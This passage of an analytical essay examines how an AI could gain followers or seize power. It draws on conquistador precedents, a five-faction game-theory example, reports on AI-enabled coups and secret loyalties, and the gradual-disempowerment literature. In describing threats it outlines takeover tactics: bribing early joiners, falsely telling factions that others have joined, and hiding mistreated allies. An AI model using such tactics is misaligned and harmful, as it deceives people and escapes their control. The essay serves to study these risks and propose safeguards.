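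Leaders can also rely on charm. In the working draft *At the Helm, Kirk or Spock?*, Hermalin (2014) asks why even unemotional people might respond to a charismatic leader. They ought to be suspicious of an emotional appeal, since a leader with good news could just give them the facts. But a charismatic leader makes emotional appeals more often, including when the facts are only slightly disappointing. Unemotional followers therefore treat her appeal as weaker evidence of bad news than the same appeal from a dull leader, and they work harder after hearing it. This works only if some followers do respond emotionally.

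Charm has a drawback in Hermalin's model, because a charismatic leader is tempted to use it instead of working or finding things out. Hermalin also notes that followers usually have to see and hear a leader for charisma to work, which made it hard to use across a large empire before mass media. An AI wouldn't have this difficulty, since it could talk privately with each of its followers. The campaign by users to keep GPT-4o suggests that some people would become attached to such an AI, and others might then cooperate with it because they expected those people to cooperate.

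### Could an AI show that it means what it says?

An AI would need something to lose in order to lead by example. A person who marches at the front of a crowd might be shot, but an AI that risks one copy of itself risks very little while other copies are running, and working all night uses only computing time. If effort requires almost no sacrifice, a dishonest leader can put in as much as an honest one, so followers can't use it to judge whether a leader is sincere.

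An AI could be more convincing if it left money with a lawyer, who would pay it to the followers if the plan failed. An AI that expected to fail would be less willing to do this, because it would expect to lose the money. But the followers would need to know how rich the AI was, since a million dollars would be a trivial commitment for one that had stolen a billion.

An AI could also give up some of its safety by telling its followers where its computers are and letting them control the off switch. This would be a very strong signal if the followers could be sure that it had no copies elsewhere, but they probably couldn't. Or it could build a record of keeping small promises. Copies that used one name would share a reputation, so a single broken promise could do the AI a lot of harm. That would give it a good reason to keep its word, unless it could easily start again under another name.

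The simplest solution might be to find a person to take the risks. Followers know that a human leader can go to prison. If an AI wrote the speeches and planned the campaign while a person sincerely risked their freedom for it, that risk would be real evidence, but only of what the person believed.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people will follow an AI because it has made a sacrifice. Even if they would, the sacrifice would show them that the AI expected to win, but not how it planned to treat them afterwards. An AI that planned to cheat its followers after winning might make the same sacrifices as an honest one, because it would also want to win. The flood wall example avoids this problem because the leader can't stop anyone from benefiting from the wall once it is built, so followers only have to judge whether the project will work.

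### Three small invasions

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century are a good test of how far an outsider can get with few followers of its own. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used them to argue that an AI might not need overwhelming superiority to take over the world.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and destroyed his ships so that his men couldn't retreat. He was acting illegally, and had to defeat a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him. He found allies among people who resented Aztec rule, got into the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage. In 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, who escaped with heavy losses. They recovered in the allied city of Tlaxcala while smallpox spread through the region. About 1,000 Spaniards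 returned for the final assault in 1521, with between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors on their side.

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he entered the Inca empire in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him and gave orders through him for months. After killing him, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals and ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean to control its trade. His enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did.

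Kokotajlo thinks technology helped the invaders but can't fully explain their success. If Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, those warriors probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they or their countrymen had done this sort of thing before. They could judge which promises they could break and which outrages people would tolerate, while their victims often misjudged them.

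He imagines one group of humans, advised by AI, fighting another group of humans, more than he imagines robots fighting humans. By the time the first group wins, the AI advisers have somehow become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to put down those who don't. The AI would need about the same advantage over its opponents that Cortés had over his, but no miraculous technology. He admits that he isn't a historian and that a few historical cases can't prove anything about AI.

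He also changed his mind about disease. When readers argued that epidemics had done most of the damage, he limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that limit after reading three long histories. The limit still seems sensible for Mexico and Peru, where epidemics killed rulers as well as soldiers. His best counterexample is Albuquerque's campaign in the Indian Ocean, where plague and civil war played no part, but he makes it sound more successful than it was. He says Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but Albuquerque attacked Aden that year and failed to take it, which left the Red Sea trade route open to his rivals.

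### Who led whom?

More fundamentally, historians dispute that a few Europeans conquered these places at all. On the numbers above, Spaniards made up at most about one in 80 of the attackers at Tenochtitlan, and perhaps as few as one in 200. The Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of the rest, had been fighting the Aztecs for generations. They had also fought Cortés before deciding he would be more useful as an ally.

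In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall argues that native peoples sought allies against one another just as the Spaniards did. Two rival Maya groups in Guatemala, the Cakchiquel and the Quiché, had each sent ambassadors to Mexico City before a Spanish expedition reached them in 1524. When the Inca ruler Manco besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536, their Andean allies grew from under 1,000 to more than 4,000, partly because two of Manco's own brothers changed sides. Restall thinks the Spaniards would probably have been wiped out without these allies. The brothers were acting on their own quarrel with Manco rather than following Pizarro's vision of Peru.

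In *Empires of the Weak*, J. C. Sharman similarly argues that Europeans in Asia had no general military superiority in this period, relied heavily on local partners, and mostly held small coastal positions that the great land empires tolerated. Albuquerque attacked and captured Goa in 1510 partly because Timoji, a local privateer who wanted its ruler out, had urged him to.

Kokotajlo asks why no ambitious local ruler exploited the invaders' divisions and prevailed. According to the historians, some did exploit the invaders. From Tlaxcala's point of view, a band of well-armed foreigners arrived and helped destroy its oldest enemy. Tlaxcala kept special privileges under Spanish rule long afterwards.

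Cortés led the siege but not the war, by the earlier definition of a leader. The allied armies coordinated their attacks with his and would have moved differently if his plans had been different, but they had come for their own reasons. The best evidence comes from after the disaster of 1520, when he reached Tlaxcala with a battered force and no way home. The Tlaxcalans could probably have killed him, but they kept the alliance because they still wanted the Aztecs gone.

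He did have one advantage over every local ruler, because he belonged to none of the existing sides. Cities that would never have submitted to Tlaxcala could join a foreigner without seeming to submit to Tlaxcala. An AI might appeal to groups that distrust one another for the same reason, especially if each group thought it was only using a clever tool.

The historians' reply is convincing about who did the fighting, but it makes the comparison with AI more worrying in one way. The allies were pursuing their own ends, and many of them got what they wanted in 1521, but the Spaniards still ended up ruling them, in breach of their treaties. This took decades and depended on native nobles who continued to govern and collect tribute. More Spaniards kept arriving, and epidemics kept killing people who might have resisted them. The former allies would now have had to unite against Spain, and they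 had even less practice at uniting than before.

An AI would have important disadvantages that Cortés didn't. Its computers would sit inside the society it was trying to divide, while Cortés's food supply in Spain didn't depend on the Aztecs. People have also been writing about machines that take over for more than a century, whereas the Aztecs had never heard of Europeans. But an AI could negotiate with all the factions at once, each in its own language, while Cortés needed interpreters to speak to any of them.

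### Five factions and a challenger

An example with invented numbers shows why a challenger can win without much support at the start. A society has five factions, and each decides whether to join a challenger. When *n* other factions have joined, the challenger wins with probability 0.25 + 0.15*n*. A faction that joins gets 6 if the challenger wins and −4 if it loses, and a faction that stays out gets 1. If *p* is the challenger's chance of winning, joining is worth 6*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 4, on average.

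| Other factions that have joined | Chance of winning | Value of joining | Choice if staying out pays 1 | Choice if staying out pays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | −1.5 | Stay out | Stay out |
| 1 | 40% | 0 | Stay out | Stay out |
| 2 | 55% | 1.5 | Join | Stay out |
| 3 | 70% | 3 | Join | Either |
| 4 | 85% | 4.5 | Join | Join |

Two early joiners are enough to bring in the other three factions, although no faction would have joined alone. If staying out is worth 3, four factions have to join before the fifth clearly wants to. The challenger is equally strong in both versions, which differ in how much a faction gets by staying out.

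An AI that entered a divided society like this could pay the first two factions to join, so it wouldn't need to be popular. The first faction is 2.5 worse off joining than staying out and the second is 1 worse off, so payments totaling just over 3.5 would bring in everyone. If staying out is worth 3, the first three factions would need 4.5, 3 and 1.5, a total of 9, and the fourth would need a small payment to break the tie.

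The challenger might not have to pay anyone if some factions were desperate. Suppose one faction's payoff from staying out is −2, because a neighbour is slowly wearing it down, as the Aztecs did to Tlaxcala. It will join even if no one else does, since the payoff from joining alone is −1.5. A second faction, whose payoff from staying out is −1, will then join, and the three contented factions will follow. Most of the society was reasonably happy, but its two unhappiest factions brought all of it over to the challenger's side.

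The AI could also succeed by falsely telling each of three factions that the other two had already joined. If all three believed it and joined, each would then have two real partners and no reason to leave when it discovered the lie. An AI that could fake messages from the other factions would be well placed to try this. The factions could protect themselves by talking to one another directly before deciding, if they could verify one another's identities.

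So far the factions have assumed that the challenger will keep its promises. Suppose instead they think there is an even chance that it will cheat them after winning and leave them with nothing. A win is then worth 3 on average, and joining is worth 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 4. With three others already in, that comes to 0.9, which is still less than the 1 they get by staying out. Distrust therefore raises the number of early joiners needed from two to four, the same increase that came from tripling the reward for staying out. An AI's past treatment of its allies would therefore matter a great deal, and it would have reason to let each new faction hear only about the allies it had treated well.

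The factions could make themselves safer by improving life for the worst-off faction, since a challenger would try to recruit that one first. They could also promise to defend any faction the challenger attacked, which would make staying out worth more. If staying out were worth more than 4.5, no faction would join, no matter how many others had. But the factions would have to believe the promise before the challenger arrived, and groups that have fought one another for years may find an outsider easier to trust.

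## What changes when rulers and firms need fewer people

People who try to seize power can fail because the factions they need refuse to back them, or because troops they already command refuse orders. In August 1991, the heads of the Soviet army, police and secret service tried to take over the government. They confined the president to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow, where their opponents had gathered at the Russian parliament building. Officers of a special forces unit refused to storm the building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

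The old idea that power rests on obedience assumes that the powerful can't replace the people who obey them. If AI did the work of soldiers, officials and workers, and taxes on its profits funded the government, people could still refuse to cooperate, but that wouldn't stop anything.

The dependence argument is about whether an AI needs people, but whether powerful people will keep needing everyone else matters more here. Somebody might end that need deliberately by using AI to seize power, or firms and governments might end it gradually while trying to save money. The AI would not need aims of its own in either case.

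### Taking power with fewer accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that very capable AI could let a few people, or even one, take over an established democracy. It describes three risk factors, each of which replaces a different kind of human help.

*Singular loyalty* means that a head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leader then doesn't have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd because they have sworn to defend a constitution or have relatives in the crowd.

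The people who run an AI project could give a system a *secret loyalty* by training it to serve them while it appears to serve its buyer. For example, military robots might pass every security test and later carry out a coup for the developer. Without such robots, a plotter would have to recruit accomplices inside the army, and any of them might reveal the plan.

With *exclusive access*, a few people in a company or a government can use AI abilities that nobody else has, such as superhuman skill at designing weapons, hacking or planning. They no longer need to persuade experts to work for them, and they can build up power until a coup is easy. In all three cases a person chooses the goal, so the AI can remain a tool.

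Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coup succeeds only if ten commanders all obey, and each has a 0.8 probability of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If AI that always obeys replaces five of the commanders, the chance rises to 33 per cent, and if it replaces eight, to 64 per cent. Even two human commanders would therefore stop the coup about a third of the time. Real commanders watch one another and tend to obey or refuse together, so ten of them would be less of a safeguard than this example suggests.

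Refusing an order also fails to stop it when a ruler can find somebody else to carry it out. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, and other officers led the troops into the city. AI could make every soldier and official as easy to replace as he was.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the same point about dictators in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. Automated forces would have no such limits. He worries that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He is most afraid of China's government, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres,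 and AI companies, including his own. Davidson and his colleagues put more emphasis on developers, because whoever trains a system is best placed to give it a secret loyalty.

Amodei admits that his remedies are partly in tension. He wants democracies to have AI weapons good enough to defeat autocracies. But he also warns that these tools need so few operators that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its forces on its own citizens. He proposes banning domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and giving other branches of government some oversight of autonomous weapons. Anthropic has supplied AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so it has a commercial interest in his advice to arm democracies.

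### Who could still refuse

A coup with AI would still need people, but many of them would play their part much earlier than in a conventional coup. Somebody has to train the AI, legislators have to pay for automated forces, and officials have to put them into service. Any of them could refuse, but they would be refusing an ordinary contract that might have good military reasons behind it. They might also be deciding years before anyone planned a coup, when there was no plot to object to.

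After the coup, the new rulers would still need farmers, electricians and chip makers until AI became self-sufficient, so a general strike could hurt them. But the strikers would face AI forces that could guard power stations without rest and would not change sides.

The plotters would also be taking a risk with the AI. If they replaced soldiers and officials with AI that turned out to have aims of its own, few people would be left to restrain it, and a human coup could become an AI takeover. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups are not always careful.

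Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against each risk factor. Developers would make and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, and governments would set principles for their own use of it, so that a system didn't simply obey whoever was in charge. Auditors would look for secret loyalties. AI projects would share their best systems with several groups, so that nobody had exclusive access. Governments would also watch the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

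Buying robots from several suppliers is meant to restore something like the ten commanders, because a disloyal developer would control only some of the robots. It wouldn't help if all the robots obeyed the same president. Protection against a president requires robots that will refuse certain orders, and courts and legislators that can check this for themselves. Davidson and his colleagues hope that leaders will agree to such limits while nobody knows who will be in a position to abuse AI. This seems more realistic for a law about AI companies than for one that limits the government passing it.

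### Losing influence without a coup

The same limits could weaken without anyone plotting. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over the institutions they live under even if no AI sought power and AI's abilities never improved suddenly.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions serve people, however imperfectly. People deliberately control institutions to some extent, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also run on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on people in this way.

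A person can buy a cup of coffee because growers, drivers and baristas benefit from providing it, and because someone pays her for her own work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to paying for labour. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and firms would have less reason to make what those workers want.

Firms would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. An AI can work all night, its owner can copy it cheaply, and firms don't have to pay it a minimum wage or pay payroll taxes for it. People might also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would leave firms with fewer skilled people to hire. People might not get much warning from wages. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

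*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the competitive pressure with two imaginary investment firms that have equally good AI traders. One firm has a team study every recommendation before acting on it. The other follows its AI blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and earns much more money. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, but the essay gives one writer's opinion, not the institute's.

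Competition like this can change an economy even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose careful firms and careless firms each start with half of a market. Checking takes time, so the careful firms grow by 5 per cent a year while the careless ones grow by 10 per cent. Even if no careful firm lowers its standards, their share of the market falls to 28 per cent after 20 years and about 9 per cent after 50.

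Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed the people who believed it. People would understandably let this happen, because AI companions offer patience and affection that many of them can't easily find elsewhere.

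Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its conversations, newspapers wrote about it, and this material ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. This shows a pattern passing from one machine to another, but it is weak evidence that a culture could do without people, because people did most of the early spreading out of fascination with Sydney.

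Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. If AI businesses paid most of the taxes, a government would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. Automated police would replace officers who might disobey orders. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was. Governments would accept this partly because rival countries were doing the same. Amodei agrees about the underlying danger and writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population.

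The main evidence here comes from *rentier states*, countries that live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their taxpayers. Norway is one exception. It earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably in part because it was a democracy before it found oil. Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for a few decades. But Norway's government still relies on its citizens' work and taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs them.

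### How the three reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can run in either direction. People might use the state to protect workers from the market, but companies can also influence the state. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Firms that gained from replacing people could do the same, and would have more money for it as they replaced more people.

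Some remedies also reduce one problem but create another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody goes hungry, but citizens come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. If the government also protects them from manipulative AI, it gains more control over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the government instead leaves it more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

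This could end in two ways. In *relative disempowerment*, people live well, perhaps better than now, but have little say in where society is going. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't reliably get what they need, because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains that feed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare absolutely disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they don't understand or influence.

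### Couldn't people vote, own or regulate?

People who saw this coming could try to prevent it with the powers they already have. Kulveit and colleagues discuss several of these powers and expect each to be weaker than it looks.

Ownership could keep people comfortable for a long time, since shareholders receive profits whether or not they work. But it might not keep them in charge if AI made the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' decline was slow, though, and many of their descendants are still rich. The comparison is more worrying for people who own very little.

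Regulation might require a person to approve important decisions, or forbid AI systems to own property. Such rules would reduce firms' profits, and the larger the loss, the harder firms will try to evade them. A country that adopted them alone might also fall behind countries that didn't, and the most powerful countries would then be those where ordinary people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, unless many countries adopt them together.

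Economists might argue that people would still find work, because two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Amodei answers that if AIs were thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could outweigh that gain. People who did find work might also earn very low wages.

People could switch the AI off as a last resort, but MIRI's essay is mainly about why they wouldn't. If a hospital saves 200 lives a week with AI and saved 100 without it, removing the AI means letting another 100 people die each week. As the AI improves, shutting it down would do more harm. The essay gives the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the US government considered turning off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and Americans were asked only to dim their lights for a minute if they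 wished.

A tribute to an inventor is weak evidence of what people will do to save themselves. In the spring of 2020, many governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks because of COVID-19. But people were visibly dying when those governments acted, and opposition grew as the closures went on. With gradual disempowerment, there might never be a moment when everyone can see that there is an emergency.

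The essay also differs from *Gradual Disempowerment* in assuming that, after people hand over control, a later AI will have goals incompatible with human survival and will use the systems it has been given. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't need that assumption, because its scenario can result entirely from people and institutions following their own incentives.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that society would slide into disaster without a fight. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out conflict and organised opposition. Drawing on Alex Roland's work on military technology, he says that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. They decide based on what they expect to happen, and expectations can themselves do damage,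 as when customers who expect a sound bank to fail ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore cause an upheaval before AI itself did.

Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* says much more about why resistance would fail than about who would resist. But it does discuss resistance, and it says that people can still intervene. It argues that individual people and countries can decline to adopt AI, but that competition rewards those who adopt it. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while other countries kept building them, so a rich country can give up a useful technology. Germany could do this safely because nobody was likely to conquer or bankrupt it for lacking reactors, but a country might not feel as safe without AI in its army. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show which side would win the conflicts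 he expects.

### When AI's gain is people's loss

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) shows that people don't necessarily lose power when AI gains it. *Power-over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, while *power-to* is the ability to get things done. If somebody gains illegitimate power over you, you lose by definition. But when a researcher gains money and influence by curing cancer, her patients gain as well. Most arguments that AI will seek power are about power-to, so they need another step to show that people will be worse off.

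Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. *Domination* means that others exercise illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build a good life, because they lack food or shelter, for instance. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity has no influence over where civilisation goes. People can suffer one of these losses without another. In one of his examples, people keep the Earth and live well on it while AIs run the rest of the galaxy, so people are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Relative disempowerment is a more familiar example. After a successful coup, a few people dominate nearly everyone else, but humanity as a whole isn't disenfranchised, because those few still decide its future.

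Bales's analysis complicates the idea that being needed keeps people safe. An AI has a reason to control people only if their labour is useful to it or their resistance is dangerous, and it must also be strong enough to succeed. Bales calls the range of abilities that meets these conditions the *Goldilocks zone*. An AI far above this zone might leave people alone, and one inside it might still prefer to trade with them. So people whom nobody needs may be less likely to become forced labourers.

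People whom rulers and firms no longer need could still starve. An AI that takes land and energy for its own purposes harms people without having to control them. So does a dictator with a robot army, who has less reason to make his subjects work and also less reason to feed them.

Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is speculative because it depends heavily on AI systems having vast, open-ended goals. This is a reasonable doubt about a takeover, but it has less force against Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument could hold even if each AI system had only a narrow goal, such as running one warehouse well. Bales sets aside the slow loss of control through complexity. He notes that many systems with modest appetites might together take what people need, as locusts strip a field, but says that studying how they would interact would require a separate paper.

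### Is it harm done by AI?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many agents, none of which causes a decisive event alone. This leaves nobody to accuse of causing the overall loss. A manager who replaces a clerk with software does so freely, to cut costs. Her decision contributes to the loss of human influence, but the wider result would be the same if she kept the clerk.

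Gradual disempowerment is a harm from AI in the sense that smog is a harm from cars. Every driver adds a little smog, though no driver wants it and every car is working normally. The air would be cleaner without cars, but it would be odd to say that the cars did it. A coup is something people do with AI, and they deserve the blame for it. The phrase "done by AI" is better kept for cases in which an AI's own pursuit of an outcome brings about the harm, as in a takeover.

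Making AI do exactly what its user wants would not prevent either of the human routes to disempowerment, because someone plotting a coup and a manager cutting costs both want an obedient AI. An AI that refused to help with a coup would stop the plotter, but it would have no reason to refuse the manager.

To prevent a coup, it makes sense to watch the few people who could stage one and to act before they have automated forces to command. The example of the ten commanders suggests requiring a few people to approve what those forces do and making those people hard to dismiss, because an approver whom the president can replace in an afternoon adds very little protection.

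Harm that nobody plans can still be reduced, as cities reduced smog with standards that applied to every new car. Kulveit and colleagues suggest first measuring gradual disempowerment, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how hard laws are for people to understand. They also suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

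The earlier market example shows why a common standard would be hard to keep. If a rule slowed the careless firms to the careful firms' 5 per cent growth, each group would keep its half of the market. But after 20 years the whole market would be 43 per cent smaller than without the rule. A neighbouring country could get that extra output by not adopting the standard, so countries that adopted it would need a way to detect and penalise those that didn't.

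Protecting people from gradual disempowerment could also make a coup more tempting. If one government collects the taxes on AI and pays everybody's income, whoever seizes that government can cut off anyone who objects. Several independent funds could pay the income instead, or people could own shares in AI companies outright. A usurper would then have to take over more institutions, though the shareholders would still need a court willing to enforce their rights and police to carry out its orders.
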